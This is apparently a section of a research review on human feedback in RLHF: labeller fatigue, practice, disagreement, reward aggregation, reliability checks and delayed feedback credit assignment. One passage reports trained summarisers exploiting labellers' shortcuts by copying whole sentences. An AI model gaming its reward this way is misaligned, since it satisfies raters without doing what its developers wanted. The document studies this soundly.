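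Known right answers would give a better measure than agreement. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each sorted 200 small photographs into categories. One person's accuracy fell sharply after about 120 images. This person was one of three chosen because their accuracy changed during the session, so the case shows that such a drop can happen but not how common it is. The paper also cites a study of trainee radiologists whose performance declined over each working day, partly recovered after the midday break, and recovered less towards the end of the week.

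### Practice works in the opposite direction

People also get better at labelling with practice. Kaufmann and colleagues expect this to matter in RLHF because the task may be unfamiliar at first and the queries are repetitive. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), people sped up over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. The 42 participants in the main study of *FARPLS* also sped up as they worked through 115 pairs of robot clips.

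Practice and fatigue can cancel each other out. If experience raises a labeller's accuracy by five points in the second hour and tiredness lowers it by five, accuracy stays the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither effect exists. Fatigue may also set in only after most of the learning is over. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a laboratory study, found that people showed signs of fatigue after an hour. Many RLHF experiments with volunteers last an hour or less, so their participants may be improving for most of the session, while professional labellers work for much longer.

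Speed is a poor guide to whether practice or fatigue has the stronger effect, because both skilled and careless people work fast. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) monitored fatigue by timing each participant on each of 60 pairs of stories. It kept the answers of one unusually fast participant partly because that person's pace was steady, but a steady pace doesn't show that the answers stayed equally good. In Abdulmumin and colleagues' study, the students spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about. They sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement was stable, which looks more like practice than carelessness.

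### Time and difficulty change together

In RLHF, the queries also change while the labeller is working, because the policy improves between rounds. Later clips may be harder or easier to compare than early ones, so the rising agreement in Metcalf and colleagues' crowd does not show whether practice or fatigue affected the labels.

The invented figures below show how often a labeller picks the better clip. They assume that fatigue lowers this rate by five percentage points in the second hour, and that the rate is ten points lower for clips from a trained policy than for clips from an untrained one.

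| Source of the clips | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 85% | 80% |
| Trained policy | 75% | 70% |

An ordinary training run fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells, because labellers see the untrained policy first and the trained one later. The researcher sees a fall from 85% to 70% and can't tell how much of it is due to fatigue. Filling the other two cells requires saving clips from every stage of training and showing them in random order. This can't be done while the policy is still learning from the labellers' answers, because the later clips don't exist yet. But researchers could mix some old clips into the later rounds, or bring in a fresh labeller halfway through to answer the same queries as someone who has worked since the start.

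*FARPLS* starts labellers on pairs of clips that differ clearly and moves on to similar ones, so that they can settle on their criteria. Participants using it slowed down slightly near the end. The paper suggests that the pairs had become harder, but tiredness could also explain the slowdown.

Giving each labeller a different random order also spreads the distortions caused by order across the items. Even when people are fresh, their answers depend on what they have just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that giving one label can make the same label more or less likely for the next item. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that judgements change with the order of the items. If everyone sees the same order, everyone's answers may be distorted at the same points.

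Repeated queries can show whether a labeller has become less consistent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) asked people to mark writing from research papers as annoying or not, in random order and with hidden repeats. One labeller gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats, and a second did so on 67. The second labeller used "annoying" more often in the later of two batches, but the rate was flat within each batch. The labeller did the batches on different days, so the rise looks more like a change of standard than gradual tiring. Because the order was random, the rise affected all types of text alike and did little harm to comparisons between them.

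When a pair is repeated to check a labeller's consistency, the clips should swap positions, because otherwise a labeller who always presses "left" seems perfectly consistent. The time between the first showing and the repeat should also stay the same throughout the session. *FARPLS* picks its repeats at random from all the pairs labelled so far, so later repeats tend to be of pairs labelled longer ago, which the labeller remembers less well and may have judged by different criteria. Consistency could therefore fall over a session even if nobody tired.

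The system also shows the message "Feeling tired?" after an inconsistent answer. Participants using the system were consistent on 89% of repeats, compared with 79% for those using an ordinary interface. But besides these prompts, the system gave participants new information about the clips and changed the order of queries, so the improvement can't be credited to rest or renewed attention.

### Labellers in the same state

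Fatigue is harder to deal with when it affects many labellers at the same time and in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if working conditions push many labellers' mood, attention and self-control, which they call the rater's state, in the same direction. They suggest that people who spend long periods under strain, for example reading about violence or abuse, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

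Let p₀ be the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B in an ordinary state, δ the change in this probability under strain, and f the share of labels given under strain. The expected share of labels for A is then

p̄ = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

If 20% of labels come from strained labellers and strain adds 0.15 to the probability of choosing A, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of A. Collecting more labels does not remove this systematic error, even if each labeller is strained independently of the others. It disappears only if strain shifts different labellers in opposite directions and the shifts average to zero.

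Shared working conditions make the lean harder to detect. Labellers who work for the same company, on the same shifts and with the same material, may make the same errors. If they do, each answer adds less new information. When labellers work in groups of n and their answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of labellers is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 people in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they are equivalent to about 48 independent labellers. The standard error of an evenly split vote rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, which is large enough to hide a three-point shift. Checking whether colleagues agree won't reveal the problem, because people who lean the same way agree with one another.

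Training can amplify a small bias in the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the share of labels favouring A over B shifts from 50% to 53%, A's reward rises by 0.12 relative to B's. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. At a λ of 0.1, the policy's odds of producing A rather than B are about 3.3 times what they would have been without the bias.

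The mathematics is sound, but nobody knows whether δ is large enough to matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data confirming their hypothesis, and they call their values for f, δ and ρ illustrative. The evidence that labelling causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said that their mood could decide whether they called a tweet hate speech, and another found such work so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes. These accounts make it plausible that a labeller's state affects their labels, but not that it affects most labellers in the same way.

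Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that labellers' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing material. Only the companies that hold the labelling records can check this. Outsiders can test whether finished models are especially comforting towards distressed users, but developers may have trained them to be so on purpose. An experiment could estimate the effect of exposure more directly by randomly assigning labellers to distressing or neutral material before they all compare the same responses. It would need safeguards for the participants.

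### Giving work to whoever is freshest

If some labellers are more tired than others, a program could send each query to someone who is still alert. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis, describes a system that ranks labellers by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The labellers it chose made fewer errors than those chosen by a version that ignored mood and fatigue, and classifiers trained on their labels were slightly more accurate.

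But the labellers were simulated, with fatigue set to lower their performance by 2% or 4%. The system was also given their fatigue levels, which an employer would have to estimate. The test therefore has the same weakness as other synthetic feedback, since it relies on assumptions about the human behaviour that most needs measuring. It shows that the ranking works if fatigue affects labellers as assumed. Fatigue might lower real labellers' performance by much more than 4%, or they might improve more from practice than they decline from fatigue.

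*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* starts from the accuracy of three real people. Its system decides whether to classify each image itself or ask a person, and learns how that person's accuracy changes over a session. For the labeller whose accuracy collapsed after about 120 images, this raised the combined accuracy of person and system from 90.4% to 93.7% in simulation. In a replay of the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, close to the simulated gains of 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9.

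This is encouraging for simulations based on human data, but the replayed answers were the same ones used to estimate how each person's accuracy changed, so the result doesn't show that the same people would tire at the same point on another day. Plotting accuracy over time also requires known right answers, which exist for photographs and benchmark tasks. For chatbot responses, researchers would have to repeat queries or include some pairs in which one response is clearly worse.

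## Why do labellers disagree with one another and with themselves?

Even rested, attentive people give different answers to the same query, and one person may answer it differently on different days. Kaufmann and colleagues call this disagreement nearly unavoidable. How much the disagreement harms a reward model depends on its cause, because random error averages out over many labels but lasting differences between people don't.

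A labeller may get distracted and press the wrong key or judge an answer without reading it. Another may read both answers carefully but have no settled preference, and so could choose differently on another day. Labellers may also differ in taste or expertise. One may like short answers while another likes detail, or a lawyer may notice a mistake that other readers miss. They may also read the instructions differently, for instance if only one of them thinks a "helpful" answer has to be friendly.

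Researchers can narrow down the cause of a disagreement by asking the same people again. Lapses and unstable judgement make a person's answers change, whereas tastes, expertise and readings of the instructions usually stay the same. Lapses should affect both easy and hard queries, while unstable judgement should mostly affect queries where the options are close. If clearer instructions make a disagreement disappear, people had probably read the old ones differently. Researchers can't make any of these checks with a dataset that has only one answer from each person.

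### Agreement depends on the task

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so if two labellers disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Deciding whether a sentence expresses a religious opinion draws on the labeller's own beliefs. Kraus and Kroll expect people to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is a factual statement, but to disagree about how to label a sentence that pities some suffering men and ends with "Bless them!"

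Measured agreement varies widely between tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 14 text-labelling tasks using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works when people skip items. Alpha averaged 0.61 for the seven tasks with higher agreement and 0.28 for the other seven. In *TaP* (2025), human labellers' agreement on 300 pairs of chatbot responses was close to 80%, even though they could also call a tie.

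Percent agreement and kappa can differ even more than in the first section's example. Two labellers for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero.

### One person, asked twice

Few studies ask people to judge the same chatbot responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before 68% of the time.

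To see what this figure implies, assume that a person has a stable preference on every pair, and that each answer matches it with probability q, independently of the other answers. As with the Bradley–Terry labeller in the first section, this gives

repeat agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

At q = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. So a person who agrees with their own earlier answers 68% of the time could be giving their stable preference 80% of the time.

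The same formula applies to two people. If they have identical tastes and each has a q of 0.8, they will agree with each other only 68% of the time, so agreement at that level is no evidence that labellers want different things. If they have opposite preferences on a share d of the pairs, agreement falls to 0.68 − 0.36d. Agreement of 59% would mean that their tastes differ on a quarter of the pairs, but calculating this requires first measuring how often each person agrees with themselves.

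The value of 0.8 is probably too low for these ten people, because they could also choose "about the same". A participant who first preferred one answer and then called the two equal was counted as having changed sides, which the formula doesn't allow for. Ties made up 18% of the judgements in the study's main dataset. If ties were equally common among the repeats, participants preferred the same answer both times in about 83% of the repeats without a tie, and q would be about 0.9. But some participants may have remembered their first judgements, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

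Participants agreed with themselves on 58.6% of pairs where they had first called one answer "slightly better", and on 73.9% where they had called it "much better". This would be expected if people waver mostly on close pairs, but the percentages come from only 29 and 46 comparisons, so the 15-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers still relied on it when they kept only the strong preferences for their reward model. This left 291 of the 821 pairs and may have removed useful information about close pairs, as selecting by agreement seems to have done in the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues.

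### Does disagreement limit how accurate a model can be?

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Agreement was higher on law (0.50) and science (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). The researchers deliberately made the comparisons hard by keeping only the two best reports on each question.

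Lv and colleagues then trained a system to predict which report the experts preferred, and it was right on 65.7% of new pairs. They argue that 71.4% is a practical upper limit for any such system, because the experts disagree on the rest. If they are right, their system could improve by only about 5.7 percentage points.

When two experts are compared, either can give an answer that departs from their stable preference. A model that always predicts the stable preference is marked wrong only when the expert departs from it. If all the experts have the same tastes, agreement of 71.4% implies that each answers according to their stable preference with probability q of about 0.83, so the model could match a single expert's answer about 83% of the time. Lv and colleagues score their system against the majority vote of three experts, which matches the stable preference with probability q²(3 − 2q),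 or about 92%.

These higher limits hold if the experts are equally unsure about every pair. At the other extreme, they might agree completely on 42.8% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. They would still agree 71.4% of the time overall (0.428 plus half of 0.572), but no model could do better than chance on the evenly split pairs.

| Where experts disagree | Limit against one expert | Limit against a majority of three |
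|---|---|---|
| Equally often on every pair | 83% | 92% |
| Only on pairs that divide experts evenly | 71% | 71% |

The true limit probably lies between these extremes, so the system falls 6 to 26 percentage points short of it. Lv and colleagues also report that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, but this doesn't narrow that range. With three answers, a pair is either unanimous or split two to one, so the figure follows from the pairwise agreement between experts. Researchers would need at least four answers per pair to show whether the disagreement is spread across many pairs or concentrated in a few.

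In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, while people repeated their own 73.9% of the time. The model may still have room to improve, because that rate of repeat agreement is compatible with a limit of about 85% on prediction accuracy.

### Three psychiatrists

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, relevance and the severity of any potential harm.

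Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.4 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicide than on responses about attention-deficit disorder, but only by 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

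Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", or how clear a response was about the limits of a chatbot. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A second thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second gave a 4.

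The interviews suggest broader differences among the psychiatrists. One first asked whether a response could hurt someone. The second also wanted it to lead the person to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold response as a failure. The third stressed culture and the user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that neither averaging the ratings nor more training in the scales would resolve the differences.

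The evidence for lasting differences between the three psychiatrists is good, but the reliability figures may overstate the problem for RLHF. On boundaries, alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative just because one person is stricter than another. If one psychiatrist rated every response 4 and another rated every response 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any response above another. If the first instead rated two responses 4 and 5 and the second rated them 2 and 3, both would choose the same response in a comparison. Jafari and colleagues don't report how often the psychiatrists would have made the same choice.

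Part of their account is also hard to interpret. They say the strictest psychiatrist saw more potential harm in the responses, based on average scores of over 4.7 on the two harm scales. But they also say every scale runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so those scores would mean very little harm.

The dispute about boundaries may come partly from the instructions. A rule on whether a response must say it comes from an AI would probably bring the scores closer together, though it wouldn't change anyone's view of what a chatbot should do. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from unstable judgement. They explained their reasoning after rating all the responses, and people don't always explain their past choices accurately.

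### Researchers and the people they hire

Labellers can agree perfectly with one another and still not give researchers what they want. In an early case, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers through Scale AI to pick the best of four texts, and sent them instructions with about 100 examples. The researchers then compared the labellers' choices with their own.

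| Who was compared | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with labellers | Positive sentiment | 38% |
| Researchers with labellers | Summaries of Reddit posts | 46% |
| Researchers with one another | Both tasks | about 60% |
| Random choices | Either task | 25% |

The researchers' own inconsistency explains only part of the gap. If the researchers share a stable preference and their mistakes fall equally on the three other options, agreement of 60% means that each researcher chose the preferred option about 76% of the time. On the same assumptions, the labellers chose the researchers' preferred option about 44% of the time on sentiment and 56% on summaries.

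A difference like this can affect the trained model. For their summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalise copying. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, which is an easy way to be accurate. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. A labeller who did this would have been consistent and followed the instructions as written.

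They also warn that it is "perilous" to have the same people train and evaluate a model. A high score then shows that the model has learned what those labellers like, including any shortcuts they take, but not that it does what the researchers wanted.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a later project that tried to prevent the problem. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, its researchers gave new labellers detailed instructions, kept in contact with them and gave them feedback on their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers 73% of the time, and with one another just as often. These were choices between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, so the rise from Ziegler and colleagues' 46% overstates the improvement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from about 0.28 to 0.46, assuming that people chose each option equally often.

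The researchers on that project agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing the comparisons. Discussion probably corrects some oversights and misreadings, but it can also lead people to adopt a colleague's opinion, as Jafari and colleagues point out. Either effect would raise the agreement figure.

Labellers chosen partly because they agree with the researchers don't necessarily agree more with one another. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI screened the labellers who produced the training data, partly by whether they agreed with the researchers' own labels. These labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for another group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening test.

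The same project also changed its instructions, telling labellers to put helpfulness first for training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller who follows both sets of instructions may choose a helpful but slightly inaccurate answer when labelling training data and reject it in the evaluation. Without a record of which instructions applied, these choices would look inconsistent.

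A vague question can have a similar effect. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar two chatbot responses were, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. One pair scored 3 out of 5 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall. Labellers who agreed on the scores for meaning and form could still disagree on the overall score if they weighted the two differently. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a proposal to collect a separate preference for each rule in the instructions, which would reveal this kind of difference.

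Longer instructions can also produce agreement that means little. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence in which researchers worked hard to make their labellers agree. The labellers ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. They had applied the definitions consistently, but few viewers would accept the result.

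### What one reward model does with two groups

Most reward models give each response a single score, whoever is reading it. Imagine that 60% of labellers prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. Everyone in the first group scores short answers 2 points above long ones, and everyone in the second group does the reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the first group choose the short answer 88% of the time and people in the second group 12% of the time. The share of all labels that favour short answers is

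0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.58.

A reward model fitted to these labels scores short answers 0.31 points higher than long ones. It would give the same scores if every labeller slightly preferred short answers, although nobody in the example has that preference. If the two groups were the same size, it would score short and long answers equally, as it would if nobody cared about length.

Training can then turn this small lead into a policy that almost always gives short answers. With a penalty strength of 0.1 for straying from the starting model, as in the last section's example, a lead of 0.31 points multiplies the odds of a short answer by about 22. A policy that gave short and long answers equally often before training would give short ones 96% of the time afterwards, so the smaller group would rarely get the long answers it prefers.

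Averaging ratings, as researchers might do with the psychiatrists' scores, has a different result. If one psychiatrist rates a response 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, a score neither gave. Jafari and colleagues object that such averages amount to a set of values that nobody chose. When labellers compare responses instead, the reward model learns a weaker version of the majority's preference, which training then strengthens.

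The "majority" here is a majority of labels, which may not be a majority of people. If one labeller supplies half the data, that person's preferences count as much as everyone else's combined. Researchers can correct for this by giving less weight to each label from people who labelled more, but only if they recorded who gave each label.

### Majority votes

The available remedies make different demands on the data, and researchers have to plan for most of them before labelling starts.

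| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several people's answers to each query |
| Estimating each labeller's reliability | Labeller identities, with repeated queries or queries that others also answer |
| Learning a distribution of preferences | Several answers per query, and labeller identities to detect groups |
| Separate models for groups | Known or inferred groups, enough labels from each, and a way to tell which group a user belongs to |

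A majority vote is simple and works well against random error. If each answer matches a shared preference with probability 0.8, the majority of three matches it 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. But with three answers per query, 3,000 answers cover only 1,000 queries.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% the formula predicts if labellers and researchers share the same tastes and are equally unsure about every pair. If all the disagreement had come from pairs that divide people evenly, voting would not have helped. Much of the disagreement in this project was therefore probably random error spread over many pairs, though the figures are too imprecise to rule out some differences of taste.

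Pooled preferences can be stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was about 0.97, so a similar set of labels from the same kind of people would give nearly the same averages, though any particular person's preferences may differ from them.

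Voting makes differences of taste harder to see. If 60% of people always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the long one, a majority of three randomly chosen voters will favour the short answer 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters will do so about 98% of the time. Researchers who keep only the results of the 101-person votes will see what looks like near-unanimous support for short answers.

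### Estimating who is reliable

Researchers can estimate how careful each labeller is instead of counting every vote equally. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a labeller considers a query carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. They compare two ways of estimating η.

One is to have an expert label some of the same queries. The labeller and the expert then agree with probability

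½ + cη/2,

where c is close to 1 if both have clear preferences that match, and close to 0 if most queries are close calls. Close calls reveal little, because even a careful labeller will often disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues calculated how many answers an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful labeller from a less careful one. On three of the four public datasets they examined, it took between 100 and 500 answers per labeller. A company that could afford so many checks might as well have the experts do the labelling.

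Their alternative is to give the labeller some queries twice. The two answers agree with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how unstable a careful person's judgement is. At δ = 0, a careful person always repeats their answer, and at δ = 1 they are as likely to change it as not. This method needs no experts, and it doesn't penalise a labeller for having unusual tastes. Liu and colleagues find that it needs fewer checks as long as careful people agree with themselves more than they agree with the expert.

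That condition may not always hold. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, but if the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were careful every time, their 68% agreement implies a δ of 0.64, or about 0.34 after the rough allowance for ties. Repeated answers also can't be used to calculate η unless δ is known. An agreement of 68% could come from someone who is always careful but often changes their mind, or from someone with perfectly stable opinions who pays attention to only 36% of the queries, and an employer might want to dismiss only the inattentive person.

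Liu and colleagues' formula also assumes, in effect, that attention doesn't lapse separately on the two occasions. If it does, η should be squared. A labeller with stable opinions who is careful 90% of the time would then agree with their earlier answers 90.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the formula would estimate their carefulness at only 81%.

A more serious problem is that people can be consistent without being careful. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will pass every check that repeats a query, though an expert would catch this on queries where the shorter answer is clearly better. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods using only calculations on existing datasets, so their comparison doesn't show how labellers behave when they know someone is checking their consistency.

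Removing unreliable labellers doesn't always improve the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that excluding workers with poor agreement didn't help. Those workers' errors may have been mostly random, so the reward model had already averaged them out, or some of the workers may have disagreed for good reasons.

### Modelling the disagreement

Researchers can also keep the disagreement in the data. If two of three labellers choose A, researchers can set y to 2/3 in the loss function from the first section instead of rounding it up to 1. Training on the three answers separately has the same effect. Both methods preserve the difference between a close vote and a unanimous one, which is lost when only the majority answer is kept.

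But the distribution of labels doesn't show where the disagreement comes from. In the example of short and long answers, 58% of labels favour short ones. That share could come from the divided population or from one in which everyone slightly prefers short answers. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which labels came from the same person. Over 20 comparisons, people with a slight preference would each choose the short answer about 12 times, while most people in the divided population would choose it about 18 times or about 2 times.

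There is less evidence that using this information produces better models. Kaufmann and colleagues cite 2023 work by Barnett and colleagues in which reward learning improved when the algorithm accounted for variation within and between labellers. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their approach before they start and storing the description with their ratings, so that a developer can see which philosophy a rating reflects, but they did not train a model this way.

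Once researchers know the groups, they can fit a reward model to each. The main drawback is that each model has less data to train on. Splitting 10,000 comparisons equally among five groups leaves 2,000 for each, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A shared model with a small adjustment for each group should need less data, because the groups will agree about many things, such as whether an answer makes sense.

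Even a good model of each group's tastes helps only if the system can identify who is using it. Jafari and colleagues think developers can choose suitable experts for a purpose-built tool such as a crisis line, but developers of a general chatbot can't tell in advance whether the next user will be curious or in danger. More information about the user isn't always enough either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when models were instructed to use personal information where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the ordinary one 41.9%.

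## What happens when feedback comes late, irregularly or not at all?

An oracle labeller answers immediately, but human feedback is subject to two kinds of delay. Reaction delay is the time, from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, that someone watching an agent live needs to notice a mistake and press a key. By then the agent is already doing something else. Turnaround delay is the time that someone comparing recorded clips or written answers takes to return the labels. It can last hours or days, and the policy may have changed by then.

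Reaction delay attaches a correct judgement to the wrong behaviour. Turnaround delay doesn't cause this mismatch, but by the time the judgement arrives, the agent may no longer show the behaviour that was judged.

Comparisons of recorded clips avoid reaction delay because each answer is linked to specific clips. Some researchers still use live feedback because it needs less computing infrastructure. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) points out that the method of Christiano and colleagues needs a simulator that runs for about 10 million steps while people label clips. Its own method learns from a person in a few thousand steps on an ordinary laptop, which suits robots that have no simulator.

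### Which action was the signal about?

Deep TAMER extends TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). The labeller watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A model learns to predict this signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. The agent doesn't add up future signals, because Knox and Stone assume that the labeller has already considered an action's consequences.

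In the game Tetris, the agent acted less than once a second, so people could judge each move before the next one. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, it acted about every 150 milliseconds. Several actions go by before anyone can press a key, so Knox and Stone spread each signal over the recent steps. They start from a function f that describes how likely each length of delay is. For a step that began a seconds before the signal and ended b seconds before it,

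credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = b to x = a.

A step's credit is the probability that the signal was about that step, and the credits of all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, assuming that nobody reacts faster.

Suppose an agent drives a car and acts ten times a second, and a labeller's feedback is equally likely to arrive after any delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The two latest steps then get no credit, and each of the six before them gets one sixth. Now suppose the car swerves for 0.3 seconds and then corrects itself, and the labeller's disapproval arrives 0.2 seconds into the correction.

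| Time before the signal | What the car was doing | Credit when spread | Credit if the last step gets it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 seconds | Correcting | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | Swerving | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 seconds | Driving normally | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose a labeller disapproves of a driving agent's swerve, but the signal arrives while the agent is correcting it. If the last step gets the whole signal, the agent learns that it should not have corrected the swerve. More signals won't fix this, even if the labeller judges correctly, because the last step is always too recent to be the one the labeller meant. Spreading each signal over several recent steps also blames some normal driving, but normal driving comes before approval too, so much of this error should average out. Neither rule does much harm when an agent does the same thing for several seconds at a time.

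For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed feedback delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. When a signal arrives at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three-eighths each. Nineteen people trained agents this way, and over the first five episodes these agents did better on average than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned from the task's own reward. But they trained no agents without spreading the credit, so the experiment doesn't show how much spreading it helped.

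Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER used a much wider window, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. With it, 15 minutes of human feedback produced an agent that outscored people at the Atari game Bowling. A window this wide nearly always includes the action the labeller meant, but at ten steps a second it would spread the credit for each signal over 38 steps. TAMER compares the signal with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for the recent steps, so the prediction for any one step can differ from the signal. Deep TAMER instead moves the prediction for every step in the window towards the full signal, even for steps the labeller wasn't judging.

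Researchers have not settled which distribution to use. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the best choice "unclear and largely unexplored". *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still uses Knox and Stone's example curve from 15 years earlier, which puts most of the credit on the last second before the signal.

### A simulated labeller who is late, silent or gone

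*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated labeller whose feedback could come late or not at all. As an agent navigated a small maze, the labeller approved every move that brought it closer to the goal and disapproved of the rest. A signal arrived at once 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The researchers also dropped some signals, and in one test the labeller stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes.

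The maze experiment compared four ways of learning. The first, DQN, used only the maze's own reward, which the agent earned mainly by reaching the goal. The second added each human signal to that reward as if it had come on time. The third, Deep TAMER, used only the human signals. The fourth, DQN-TAMER, learned one function from the reward and another from the signals, and chose the action with the highest combined score. Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER allowed for delay, but assumed that all three delays were equally likely, since real delays would be unknown.

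Adding the signals to the reward beat DQN when there was no delay, but the advantage disappeared when the signals came late. A lag of one or two steps could plausibly cause such a large loss because only 30% of the signals land on the right move. If moves towards and away from the goal are equally common, half of the other 70% will fit the move they land on by chance. About 65% of the signals are then correct, as if the labeller had answered on time but reversed 35% of the answers at random. By the formula for random reversals, the agent would need about 11 times as many signals to learn the same thing.

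Less frequent feedback hurt the methods that relied on it, especially Deep TAMER. After the labeller left, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the maze's reward and did best overall. DQN-TAMER also reduced the weight it gave to human feedback by 0.01% at every step, which halves the weight after about 6,900 steps. An agent can keep learning after its labeller leaves only if it has another reward to learn from, and tasks that need RLHF usually have none.

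In the human trial, a camera filmed a person's face while a robot car explored a maze, and software counted a happy expression as approval and expressions such as anger or sadness as disapproval. The software misread about 15% of the expressions, but the car still learned the maze. Arakawa and colleagues did not compare DQN-TAMER with the other methods in this demonstration, so their ranking is based only on the simulated labeller.

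That simulated labeller's delays and silences were also random. Arakawa and colleagues acknowledge that people's delays depend on their concentration and on how complex the scene is, but their simulation leaves this out. If people are slowest when the scene is confusing, their feedback will most often be credited to the wrong action when it would help the agent most.

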